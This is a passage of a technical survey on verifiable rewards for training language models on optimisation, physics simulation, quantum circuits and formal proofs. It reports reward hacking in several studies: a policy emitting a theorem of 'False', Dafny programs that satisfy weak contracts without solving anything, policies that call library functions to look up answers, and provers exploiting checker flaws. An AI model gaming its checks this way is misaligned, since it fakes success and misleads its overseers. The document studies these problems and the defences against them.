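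This makes sense because the policy never sees the reference value, and a wrong formulation is unlikely to match it to six digits unless the mistake leaves the value unchanged. However, the audits covered benchmark problems, whose writers usually include a constraint because it affects the answer. Real planning problems often contain many constraints that affect the answer only when demand or prices change.

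Execution is far less reliable. Zhu and Xu proved that 49 of GPT-5.4's 334 usable programs differ from the reference formulation in some respect, as do 35 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 156 and 25 of Qwen3.5's 196. The true counts may be higher because many comparisons ended as unknown. In *ORSMT* (2026), ReLoop gave an execution pass to 1,090 of the 1,114 generated programs that allowed decisions the problem ruled out.

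### A storage cost that wiped out the profit

OptiMind lets a policy revise its program over several turns after seeing the solver's output. The training reward is the share of three turns on which the program runs and returns the right value, so a program that runs but returns the wrong value adds nothing to the reward. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the output helped the policy find a mistake that raised no error.

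A timber company buys wood each quarter and either sells it at once or stores it. Storing a cubic metre for u quarters costs 70 + 100u yuan. The policy's first program applied this formula to every sale, including wood sold in the quarter of purchase. For winter wood, bought at 410 yuan and sold at 425, the profit per cubic metre became

425 − 410 − 70 = −55

when it should have been 15. Every possible sale now lost money, so the solver correctly reported that the best plan was to buy nothing and earn nothing. The policy found a profit of zero suspicious, traced it to the storage cost and removed the charge from immediate sales.

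The correction depended on the result being absurd. If the fixed charge had been 7 yuan instead of 70, the same mistake would have left a profit of 8 yuan on winter wood. The total would have looked plausible, and the solver's output would have given the policy little sign of the error.

The corrected problem also shows that a program can return the right value even when its model is wrong. The largest gap between a purchase price and a later sale price is 55 yuan, while storing wood for even one quarter costs 170 yuan, so the best plan stores no wood. A program that omitted the warehouse's capacity, or charged 70 yuan for storage regardless of duration, would still return the right profit.

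Some wrong formulations produce an explicit warning. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, seven warehouses hold 1,793 units and need 1,494 in total. The policy's formulation required each warehouse to end with exactly the amount it needed, which left no place for the surplus of 299. The solver reported that no solution existed, and the policy changed "exactly" to "at least".

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 20 billion parameters in this way. The table gives the percentage of correct values on benchmarks they had corrected. The last two columns show results with five turns allowed, and the hints are short warnings about common mistakes for each type of problem.

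| Benchmark | Before training, one turn | After training, one turn | After training, five turns with hints | GPT-5, five turns without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 66.2 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 |
| MAMO Complex | 65.0 | 85.4 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| OptMATH (linear problems) | 66.7 | 75.7 | 91.0 | 89.9 |

### Wrong reference values

These scores would be unreliable without the corrections to the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in MAMO Complex and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. Some had wrong answers, while others lacked data or were ambiguous. With the same method, the untrained model scored 40–60% on the original versions and 70–90% on the corrected ones.

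Different teams' corrections of IndustryOR also differ, both in their answers and in the problems they keep. A released SIRL model with 32 billion parameters scores between 29% and 49% across four corrected versions. A gap of a few points between systems tested on different versions is therefore very weak evidence that one system is better.

The training data have similar problems. When Zhang and colleagues re-solved the 2,700 problems in one widely used training set, 602 answers (22%) differed from the originals. The new answers came from a vote among 64 solutions by a larger model with access to the hints, so some may be wrong too.

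A wrong reference does the most damage when it results from a mistake that the policy also makes. In the factory problem with y priced at 5, suppose whoever computed the reference forgot the limit on y and recorded 20. If seven of eight sampled programs correctly return 16 and one omits the limit, only the faulty program receives a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. GRPO then strongly reinforces the faulty program and makes the correct ones less likely. If the reference were a typing error such as 61, no program would match it and the problem would not affect the update. References that come from a vote among language models are more likely to contain mistakes that the policy also makes.

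Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of poor data on supervised training. Across the three corrected benchmarks, the untrained model scored 68.2%. Training on worked solutions from the original data lowered the score to 57.9%, while training on the fully cleaned data raised it to 81.7%. The cleaning also repaired unclear problem statements and improved the worked solutions, so wrong answers account for only part of the difference.

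## Simulators that compute the reference answer

Many of the reference values in the optimisation benchmarks were wrong because people or language models had supplied them. A simulator can compute the reference instead. Researchers specify a physical system, simulate it, turn the result into a question and reward the policy for matching the simulated result. The policy never operates the simulator, so it gets no credit for code that merely runs. The reference can still be wrong if the question describes a different system from the one simulated or assumes different physics.

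### Physics problems made from simulated scenes

In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train models on mechanics. They first tried having models write the simulator code, but the code often failed to run or got the physics wrong. Their system, Sim2Reason, therefore generates its own scenes for MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics.

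Each simulation is built from simple bodies, such as blocks, spheres and pulleys, with parameters such as mass. Bodies are combined into physically sensible "entities", such as a block hanging from a pulley, with fixed points where other entities can attach. A program picks entities at random, connects them and fills in the numbers. Every part has one template in simulator code and another in English, so the same choices produce both the simulation and the problem text. This prevents most mismatches, but if an English template left out friction, every question that used it would be flawed.

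MuJoCo then simulates the scene and records positions, velocities, forces, energies and string tensions over time. The program makes a question by picking a body, a quantity and a moment, such as the velocity of block A after 3 seconds. It can also hide a parameter and make that the unknown, or replace all the numbers with letters. The main training runs used only the plain numerical questions.

The policy receives a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's value, and nothing otherwise. The training algorithm is related to GRPO.

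### Questions with a shortcut

Suppose a 10 kg cart rolls without friction on a table, and a string over a light pulley connects it to a hanging weight of 5 kg. A block of 0.1 kg lies on the cart's frictionless top. The cart slides out from under the block, so the block's mass does not matter, and the cart accelerates at

5 × 9.81 / (10 + 5) = 3.27 m/s²

A policy that wrongly treats the block and cart as a single body divides by 15.1 kg and gets 3.25 m/s². This is well within 5% of the reference answer, so it earns the full reward. With a 5 kg block, the same mistake would give 2.45 m/s² and earn no reward.

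Prabhudesai and colleagues look for such questions by changing the scene and simulating it again. Some variants leave out one entity, while others glue moving parts together. If any variant gives the same answer as the original, they discard the question, which removes about 15% of them. The filter has to count answers within 5% as the same to catch the cart question, because the reward also counts them as the same.

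The filter seems to matter a great deal. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 5.7% of a set of olympiad problems before training, 7.1% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.2% after training on filtered ones. But the filter detects only shortcuts that ignore or merge parts of the scene. For example, the acceleration on a frictionless 15° slope is g · sin 15°, but a policy that mistakenly uses the tangent gets a value 3.5% too high and still earns the reward.

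### Where the engine and the textbook disagree

According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations*, "physics simulators already encode the rules of nature". This is largely true for mechanics. MuJoCo applies Newton's laws to rigid bodies linked by joints and strings, and Prabhudesai and colleagues added gravity between bodies, rockets that lose mass as they burn fuel, collisions with a set amount of bounce, and charged particles in electric and magnetic fields. However, MuJoCo makes some compromises that textbooks do not.

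In textbook mechanics, solid bodies never overlap, and they push on each other only when they touch. According to its documentation, the physics engine MuJoCo relaxes this condition, so a block can sink very slightly into the table beneath it. One benefit is that the engine can calculate forces from motion. If someone pushes on a rigid wall and nothing moves, the force can't be calculated this way, but if the wall is slightly soft, it can be calculated from the depth of the dent. The drawback is that some results, such as the peak force in a collision, depend on how soft the contact is.

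The simulator also advances in small time steps. Good methods avoid the steady energy growth of the Euler example, but even a small error can matter when the correct answer is close to zero. Suppose a ball is thrown upwards at 9.81 m/s, and every two milliseconds the simulator updates its velocity and then uses the new velocity to move it. After 1.99 seconds the ball has fallen back to 9.8 cm above its starting point, but the simulator puts it at 7.8 cm. The 2 cm error is tiny for a flight of nearly ten metres, but it makes the textbook answer 25% higher than the simulator's, so a policy that gives the textbook answer gets no reward.

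Physics engines sometimes simulate events that the question ignores. A textbook problem assumes the slope is long enough, but a simulated block may slide off the end or hit a pulley, which makes its acceleration jump. A program therefore checks the acceleration in a moving window and cuts off the recording where any value is at least five standard deviations from the window's average.

### Results on problems written by people

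The training questions came entirely from the simulator. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mechanics problems written by people, 77 from the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) and 512 from an Indian textbook. The first four models belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

| Model | IPhO before | IPhO after | Textbook before | Textbook after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 5.7 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 39.5 |
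| 7 billion | 10.7 | 15.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 |
| 14 billion | 16.1 | 20.5 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| 32 billion | 19.8 | 25.2 | 50.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 53.9 | 59.0 |

The IPhO gains are between 4 and 8 points, a little below the 5–10 points reported in the paper's abstract. One IPhO question is worth 1.3 points, so a gain of 4.4 points is three or four questions and could be luck for any single model. The improvement of all five models on both sets is more convincing.

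The 32-billion-parameter model's scores also rose on other collections of physics problems, from 34.4% to 52.3% on JEEBench (drawn from an Indian entrance exam), from 39.4% to 43.1% on PHYSICS and from 41.4% to 44.5% on OlympiadBench. A supervised version, trained on 200,000 question–answer pairs with solutions by stronger models, fell from 19.8% to 15.9% on IPhO.

These problems do not involve MuJoCo's soft contacts or time steps, so the gains are good evidence that the policy learned more than the simulator's peculiarities. It is less clear how much physics it learned, because some of the improvement probably comes from more careful calculation. The 32-billion-parameter model also rose from 78.4% to 82.8% on a set of mathematics problems. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the smallest model on mathematics alone, its IPhO score rose from 5.7% to 10.0%, more than half the gain it made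 from training on simulated physics.

Training with the simulator was about as useful as training on a curated set of real problems. The simulator-trained Qwen3-30B scored 40.0% on IPhO, while another model of the same size, trained on more than 5,000 physics questions from olympiads and textbooks, scored 38.6%, a difference of about one question. Both models score far below the strongest current systems, which reach gold-medal level.

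A correct answer can come from faulty working. Prabhudesai and colleagues present one solution as an example of improvement from training. The problem involves a small mass that hits a pivoted bar and bounces back at 4.30 m/s. The trained model calculates that the bar turns at 5.0 radians per second, but the correct value is 6.98. It then writes that 5 − 1.33 × 5.0 is about 4.30, although it is −1.65, and chooses the right option from four. A reward for the final answer would have reinforced this solution.

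### Unit tests for quantum programs

Ordinary computers can also simulate small quantum computers very accurately. In *Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant*, Dupuis, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs with Qiskit, an open-source toolkit for quantum computing. Templates generate each request together with several unit tests, short programs that each check a property of the result. The training system runs the model's code and the tests, sometimes on a simulator. About 10% of the problems need access to IBM's online quantum service.

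The main reward is the share of tests that pass, so a program can receive most of it without doing what the user wanted. One request called for zero-noise extrapolation, which runs a circuit at several increased noise levels and uses the trend to estimate the result on a noiseless machine. The policy's program set the noise levels and the extrapolation method but never turned the technique on, and it still received a reward of 0.8. If the other three programs in its group of four passed no tests, GRPO would give it an advantage of +1.73, the same as a fully correct program would have received in its place.

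Dupuis and colleagues used the tests in two ways. They first collected pairs of programs, one that passed and one that failed, and trained the model to prefer the one that passed. They then trained it further with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct programs on 151 problems and on a harder version that leaves out the import statements:

| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7 | 18.5 |
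| After further pretraining on Qiskit code | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Plus preference pairs | 50.3 | 26.5 |
| Plus preference pairs and GRPO | 45.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters | 51.7 | 25.8 |

The tests clearly helped, but the last stage, GRPO, had mixed results. After it, the model solved three more problems on the hard version and seven fewer on the standard one. When GRPO started from a model that had first learned from worked explanations, it added six solved problems on the hard version and three on the standard one.

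### Comparing two circuits with one random state

Tests of this kind check selected properties of a program. A verifier can also check whether two quantum circuits do the same thing to every input. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses such a check to train GraftQ, a model that rewrites circuits to use fewer gates. Two-qubit gates cause most of the errors on current machines, so removing even one is useful.

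The state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each *basis state* (a string of n zeros and ones). A circuit multiplies this list by a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix. Two circuits are equivalent if their matrices are equal up to an overall phase, which no measurement can detect. For 20 qubits, each matrix has about a trillion entries, too many to compare routinely, but the list of amplitudes has only about a million.

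The verifier therefore draws a random state ψ, with every direction equally likely (a *Haar-random* state). It simulates both circuits on ψ and computes the fidelity of the two outputs:

F = |⟨ψ| U†V |ψ⟩|²

Here U† reverses the first circuit, so F is 1 for every ψ if the circuits are equivalent. The average over all random states is

average F = (|Tr(U†V)|² + d) / (d² + d)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

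Consider a ten-qubit circuit that is correct except that it flips the sign of one basis state. Then d = 1024, and U†V has 1023 diagonal entries of 1 and one of −1, so its trace is 1022. The average fidelity is

(1022² + 1024) / (1024² + 1024) ≈ 0.996

A verifier that accepts any score above 0.99 will usually accept this circuit, which gets the sign of one basis state wrong. But an algorithm can depend on that sign. Grover's search, for example, finds one item among 1024 by repeatedly flipping the sign of the state that represents it. After 25 rounds, the chance of reading out the right item is over 99.9%, but without the flips it stays at 1 in 1024.

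### What the tolerance lets through

Li and colleagues use a much stricter tolerance and accept a circuit only if F is within 0.0001 of 1. This normally rejects the faulty ten-qubit circuit, but the outcome depends on the random state. If p is the squared size of the amplitude on the affected basis state, the fidelity is (1 − 2p)². The error is therefore invisible when p happens to be tiny. From the distribution of p, we can calculate how often a single random state would accept a circuit with one wrong sign:

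| Qubits | Average fidelity | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.883 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.996 | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0.9999 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.999996 | almost 100% |

Testing a second random state would cut the ten-qubit figure to about 0.06%. At 20 qubits, the largest size in GraftQ's training, testing more states would not help because the error would pass on practically all of them. Catching it would require a tighter tolerance or a different kind of check.

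GraftQ is unlikely to make this mistake because it builds circuits from one- and two-qubit gates, and flipping the sign of a single basis state among 1024 takes a sequence of them. Li and colleagues prove that one wrong gate produces a much larger error than that sign flip. The rest of the circuit cancels out of the trace, so the size of the error depends only on the gate. Even the smallest such error lowers the average fidelity by about 0.14.

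Their measurements agree, since a single random state rejected all 11,296 wrong circuits among the 32,000 generated for 5 to 14 qubits. For the final results, the researchers checked all 80,674 selected circuits with a symbolic method instead of the random test, and every circuit passed. Those with up to ten qubits also passed a comparison of the full matrices.

However, these circuits were randomly generated, and an error confined to one basis state may be more likely in circuits for structured tasks such as Grover's search. Li and colleagues name structured algorithms as a next step for training and evaluation.

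### Better circuits than the reference

The reference in GraftQ comes from PyZX, an established program for simplifying circuits. The new circuit must do the same thing as the reference but can be built differently. An equivalent circuit gets a reward between 1 and 3, depending on how many fewer gates it has than PyZX's version. A wrong circuit gets at most 0.2, in proportion to its fidelity. The policy can therefore improve on PyZX, which is impossible when the reward depends only on matching a number.

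Before reinforcement learning, GraftQ imitated PyZX and found an equivalent circuit within eight attempts for 67.7% of the test circuits with 20–100 gates. Reinforcement learning raised this to 94.1%. GraftQ's version had fewer two-qubit gates than PyZX's for 23.6% of the circuits it solved. It did worse on longer circuits, solving 50.7% of those with 201–300 gates and removing fewer two-qubit gates on average than PyZX did.

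*RubriQ* (Guo and Pan, 2026) trained a language model to write circuits from a description and gave no reward when average fidelity was below 0.99. The share of correct outputs rose from 7% to 91%. The 0.99 threshold would accept the circuit with one wrong sign at nine or more qubits, but the model's targets have at most eight, and at eight the faulty circuit's fidelity is 0.984. Guo and Pan note that the threshold accepts a quantum Fourier transform (a standard building block) on five or more qubits when its smallest rotation is missing. Engineers often omit such rotations on purpose, so whether this is a false positive depends on the request.

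They also tested a reward that gave wrong circuits credit for their fidelity. With this reward, the share of correct outputs stalled at 76–77%. For one family of targets, the policy settled on circuits with a median fidelity of 0.958, and only seven of the 128,000 outputs from two runs were correct circuits for these targets. When a group contains no correct circuit, GRPO reinforces the wrong circuit with the highest fidelity. GraftQ gives similar credit but may have avoided this problem because it started from a model that was already right 61% of the time, so most groups probably contained a correct circuit.

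Guo and Pan defined the correct Fourier transform by a function in Qiskit's library, which the policy could also call. In a test on new targets, three of the trained policies produced 117 correct circuits, all by calling this function. The circuits matched the reference perfectly, but the policies had learned to look up the answer instead of designing a circuit. The full reward also favoured circuits with fewer resource-intensive gates. The trained policies never used fewer of these gates than the reference, whereas PyZX reduced the number by a factor of 1.3. Guo and Pan suggest prohibiting library calls in the prompt. Blocking the function in the environment where the policy's code runs would be more reliable.

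## Proof checkers that accept valid proofs of the wrong statement

The random-state test for quantum circuits can miss an error because it uses only one or two inputs. A proof checker does not sample inputs, so if it accepts a proof that a program sorts every list correctly, the program does so even for lists nobody has tried. But this guarantee covers only the formal statement, which a person or a language model had to write. A policy can therefore earn the full reward with a valid proof of something trivial or something the user did not mean.

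### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. Most proofs consist of commands called tactics, such as "simplify" or "try each case", which Lean expands into basic logical steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, so a faulty tactic should not let a false theorem pass.

As the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, acceptance by the kernel means that the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Three axioms are standard:

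| Axiom | What it says |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal |
| `Classical.choice` | It is possible to pick an element from any type that has one |
| `Quot.sound` | When objects are grouped by a relation, related objects end up in the same group |

An author can declare extra axioms in Lean, and a theorem that uses them is only as reliable as they are. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning and treats as an extra axiom. A single command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, so anyone can see whether part of the proof is missing.

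None of this establishes that the theorem says what its author intended.

### How a correct proof can miss the point

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction has to return one of them. When the true result would be negative, Lean returns zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero also returns zero. These conventions can make a false claim provable or a true one unprovable:

| Claim about natural numbers | Ordinary arithmetic | Lean |
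|---|---|---|
| n − (n + 1) = 0 for every n | False | True |
| (a − b) + b = a for every a and b | True | False (a = 2 and b = 3 give 3) |

Contradictory hypotheses are more dangerous because any conclusion follows from them. Suppose a translation assumes that x is greater than 2 and less than 1. No such number exists, so Lean can derive a contradiction and use it to prove that x = 17 or, with the same two-line proof, that x = 18.

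*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One problem concerned the smallest period N of a repeating word, and its formal translation assumed that no number below N is a period. This apparently included zero, which counts as a period of every word because shifting a word by zero places changes nothing. The assumption could never hold, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

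A statement can also be empty, like `theorem answer : True`, which type-checks no matter what problem it is supposed to translate. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists versions that are harder to spot, such as defining a problem's central concept as `True`, so that the theorem looks normal but the definition it relies on has no content.

Questions are particularly easy to formalize as statements that can be proved without answering them. *Sage* (2026) gives the example of a request to find all x with some property P, which a translator might express as "there is a set S that contains x exactly when P(x) holds". A prover can choose S to be the set of all x for which P(x) holds, and Lean accepts this as a complete proof even though it only restates the question.

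Such faults occur even in widely used benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a mechanical proof of the fault, such as a counterexample. The counts do not give an error rate, because most of the other findings are warnings, such as that a denominator might be zero, and some problems appear in more than one version.

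In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts compare formal statements with the original problems. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F (school competition problems) and 38.5% of those in ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics).

### FormaRL and the theorem that said "False"

Translating mathematics into Lean is called *autoformalization*. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained models to do it by reinforcement learning. The policy receives a theorem in English and writes a Lean statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The reward is 1 if the statement passes two checks and 0 otherwise:

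- Lean's compiler accepts it (the syntax check).
- A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges that its conditions and conclusions are the same as those of the original (the consistency check).

To find out whether the compiler would be enough on its own, Huang and colleagues trained separate policies with each check removed and tested them on ProofNet:

| Reward | Passes the syntax check (%) | Judged consistent (%) |
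|---|---|---|
| Syntax check only | 100 | 0 |
| Consistency check only | 0.27 | 74.66 |
| Both | 35.58 | 57.14 |

With the syntax check alone, the policy soon wrote the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. The published example is a theorem that states only `False`. It is named `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, although the problem was about the imaginary part of a function.

This is the same collapse as the one from brackets to cubes in computer-aided design, but here researchers observed it directly. Before training, only about 2% of the base model's translations of ProofNet problems passed the syntax check, so an early `False` would usually have been the only output in its group to earn a reward. Requiring a proof would have blocked `False`, which has none, but the policy could have switched to `True`.

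With the consistency check alone, the policy copied the English problem into its answer, which preserved the meaning but was not Lean. Neither of these policies produced any statement that passed both checks.

The full reward worked much better. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with it raised the share of statements that passed both checks on ProofNet from 4.0% to 26.2%, though training had used the English versions of those problems, but not their Lean translations. On 1,000 textbook problems that were new to the model, the share rose from 2.4% to 9.6%.

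### What a fallible judge costs

The consistency check stopped the collapse, but the reward was no longer deterministic. The judge samples its answer, so the same translation can pass once and fail the next time.

When used as a judge on ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 77% of the reference translations and rejected 93.5% of translations that another model had deliberately corrupted. If all four statements in a group compile but are wrong, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.935⁴, or about 24%. If it accepts exactly one, training strongly reinforces that statement. The policy's own mistakes may also be harder to notice than deliberate corruptions.

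In the example that Huang and colleagues give for the full reward, the Lean version misstates the problem, which is to prove that a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function is constant if its imaginary part is constant. One hypothesis implies that every set of complex numbers is open. This is false, because a single point is not an open set, so any conclusion follows from the hypothesis. Another hypothesis is meant to require that the imaginary part be constant, but it requires only that equal values of the function have equal imaginary parts, which is true of every function.

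To look for reward hacking, Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 samples from each of two systems by hand. The table gives the share of compiling statements that passed each review:

| System | Human review (%) | Qwen2.5-7B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer, trained on worked examples | 25.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained with FormaRL | 38.8 | 50.4 |

The judge scored both systems about 12 points too high. This error was no larger after reinforcement learning, so Huang and colleagues found no evidence of reward hacking. The improvement is probably real, but at least 23% of the FormaRL statements that this judge accepted were wrong by human standards. The comparison is also indirect, because the main training runs used a different judge, DeepSeek-V3, and a policy could have learned to exploit that model's weaknesses instead.

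The choice of judge affected what the policy learned. When Huang and colleagues trained with the weaker Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, more of the textbook statements compiled (28.5% against 18.6%), but a smaller share of those that compiled counted as consistent (41% against 52%), even though the same weaker model did the scoring.

ReForm uses a similar reward, which requires a statement to pass both Lean and a language model's consistency check. It also rewards the model being trained for accurately criticizing its own drafts.

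### Contracts for programs

Program verifiers apply the same idea to software. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, each method can have a contract. A *precondition*, marked `requires`, restricts the inputs, and a *postcondition*, marked `ensures`, states what must be true when the method finishes. The verifier turns the program and its contract into logical formulas called proof obligations, which an automatic solver tries to prove for all permitted inputs.

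Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a method that searches an array for a value x and returns a position i. Its contract has three postconditions:

1. i lies between 0 and the length of the array.
2. If i is less than the length, the element at position i is x.
3. x does not occur before position i.

Together they require the first position of x, or the array's length if x is absent. Leaving out either of the last two allows a program that never looks at the array:

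| Postconditions | A program that verifies |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Always return the length, as if x were absent |
| 1 and 3 | Always return 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Only a correct search |

The verifier correctly accepts the programs in the first two rows, because its check does not cover what is missing. The same happens when an optimisation model omits a constraint but still reaches the right value.

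### Specification hacking in Dafny

Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows a policy learning to use such gaps. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B on 618 programming exercises that already had Dafny contracts. A program that verified earned a reward of 1, and one that built but did not verify earned 0.1. Changing the contract or telling Dafny to skip verification earned nothing.

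The average reward on 265 held-out exercises rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because the reward included credit for building, an average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. This looked like a great success for a small model that started with almost no ability in Dafny.

Tan then read the outputs that the system had logged throughout training for five held-out exercises. The programs had become very short and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. Tan identified three patterns.

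One exercise, about packing cowbells, had a contract that asked only for a result of at least zero. The policy's program was

`result := 0;`

This satisfies the contract for every input and solves nothing.

In another exercise, the contract defined a helper function that calculated a farm's remaining area as a·b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal that function's value. The policy called the helper and returned its output. The answer is correct and might satisfy a user, but the policy only had to copy the helper's name from the prompt. Policies trained to build quantum circuits similarly called the library function that defined the correct answer.

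The policy also drifted towards templates that build but prove nothing. The credit is only 0.1, but its size makes no difference to GRPO when none of the sampled programs verifies. The same is true of OPT-Zero's credit for code that runs.

Five exercises are too few to tell how much of the 58% came from these shortcuts, but Tan's next step, filtering a larger collection, gives a rough indication. Claude Opus 4.5 rated every Dafny task in the collection for difficulty, how faithfully the contract expressed the task, and how much of the solution the contract leaked. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source passed, although some of the others failed for being too easy.

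Training on the filtered tasks raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but the reward then fell to 0.097 within 30 steps. The reward on the training tasks also fell, so overfitting does not explain the drop. The filtered set also drew on other sources and required a different output format, so the lower scores do not measure the effect of weak contracts alone. Later, letting the policy read the verifier's error messages and revise its program up to three times raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

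### An audit that outranks the verifier

Tan's policy did not change the contracts, but a policy can try to change them or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma and colleagues therefore built an audit that can overrule the verifier. It extracts the specification from each submitted program, requires it to match the original exactly, and searches for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof.

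Their reward is

s = Ω − 1.0 · [specification changed] − 3.0 · [proof check failed] + 2.0 · [verified with an intact proof]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A changed specification also forfeits the bonus. Ω, the weighted share of proof obligations that the program satisfies, gives credit for partial progress. When the policy writes the whole program, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety obligations, such as staying within an array, a weight of 0.5. If a task has three postconditions and two safety obligations, a program that fails only one postcondition has

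Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.78

The penalties are large enough to put every kind of cheating below an honest failure:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The system counts the proof obligations before the policy starts, so the policy gets no reward for adding easy ones. For example, Dafny usually needs *loop invariants*, facts that stay true on each pass through a loop, and a policy could add the invariant `true`, which is always easy to prove.

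When the task is only to complete a proof, the reward also uses probes that the policy never sees. The system takes the annotations from a reference proof, inserts each one into the policy's program as a separate assertion, and checks whether the verifier can prove it. In the array search, one probe would be that x has not appeared before the current position. An invariant that only limits the position to the array's bounds is too weak to prove this, so the probe fails.

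This reward worked well on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks that passed both the verifier and the audit:

| Training of a 35-billion-parameter model | Completing a proof | Writing the program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Supervised, on reference solutions | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Reward with partial credit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

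Partial credit helped most on the harder task, where the simpler reward often gave a whole group zero.

The audit deals with one of the three ways a verifier fails, a policy that tampers with the check. It cannot fix another, an acceptance condition that is too weak, as in the cowbell exercise. The program that returns 0 for that exercise leaves its contract intact and satisfies every obligation, so it would score the maximum of 3.

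In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, the agent had to fix a problem in a real Python project and also write a small verified program with the required behaviour. The best rates after training were 88.1% for small programs that verified and 72.5% for fixes that passed the project's own tests. The proof applied only to the small program, and nothing required the fix to behave the same way.

### Frozen statements and permitted axioms

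Lean users can get similar protection from Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. A trusted person writes a challenge file that states the theorem without a proof, and the prover submits a solution file. Comparator checks that the theorem statements in the two files match exactly, including every definition they use. It also checks that Lean's kernel accepts the proof and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The example on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits only the three standard axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

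*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system of agents that proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics competition. EasyProver can edit only the proof, because everything up to the end of the theorem's statement is frozen.

Ganguly and colleagues have one agent write a statement about a program before a separate agent, the prover, sees it, so the prover cannot choose an easier one. The prover may then prove either the statement or its negation. A disproof exposes a false statement, which would otherwise look like a very hard problem. On an industrial benchmark of 600 tasks, EasyProver proved 588 and disproved nine.

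Ganguly and colleagues suggest using these results as rewards but have not yet done so. Disproofs cannot identify statements that are true but too weak, and weak statements may well be easier to prove. In a sample of 2,000 generated statements, EasyProver proved 84% of those about edge cases but only 31% of those that set out a full contract. Rewarding provable statements would therefore push the agent that writes them towards edge cases.

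The checking software can have faults of its own, and at least one prover has profited from such a flaw. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, therefore listed the axioms behind every proof that had compiled in their experiments and removed those that depended on a missing proof. The table shows the effect on one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on 659 PutnamBench problems:

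| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Without the audit, quadrupling the number of independent attempts seems to solve five more problems, but only one of the five is actually solved. Guided search still does much better. The same audit found no such proofs from the two other provers in the study. The audit takes only one extra command per proof, so there is little reason to leave it out of a training reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend the strictest available checks for rewards.

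### Checking the statement itself

Once the proof is known to be valid, the main remaining risk is a faulty statement. A program can easily detect some faults by searching for a counterexample, or by trying to prove the statement with a single basic tactic, which should fail on a serious problem.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for contradictory hypotheses that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The idea came from a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A translation of the Lean statement back into English had seemed faithful, but two of the statement's hypotheses could not both be true.

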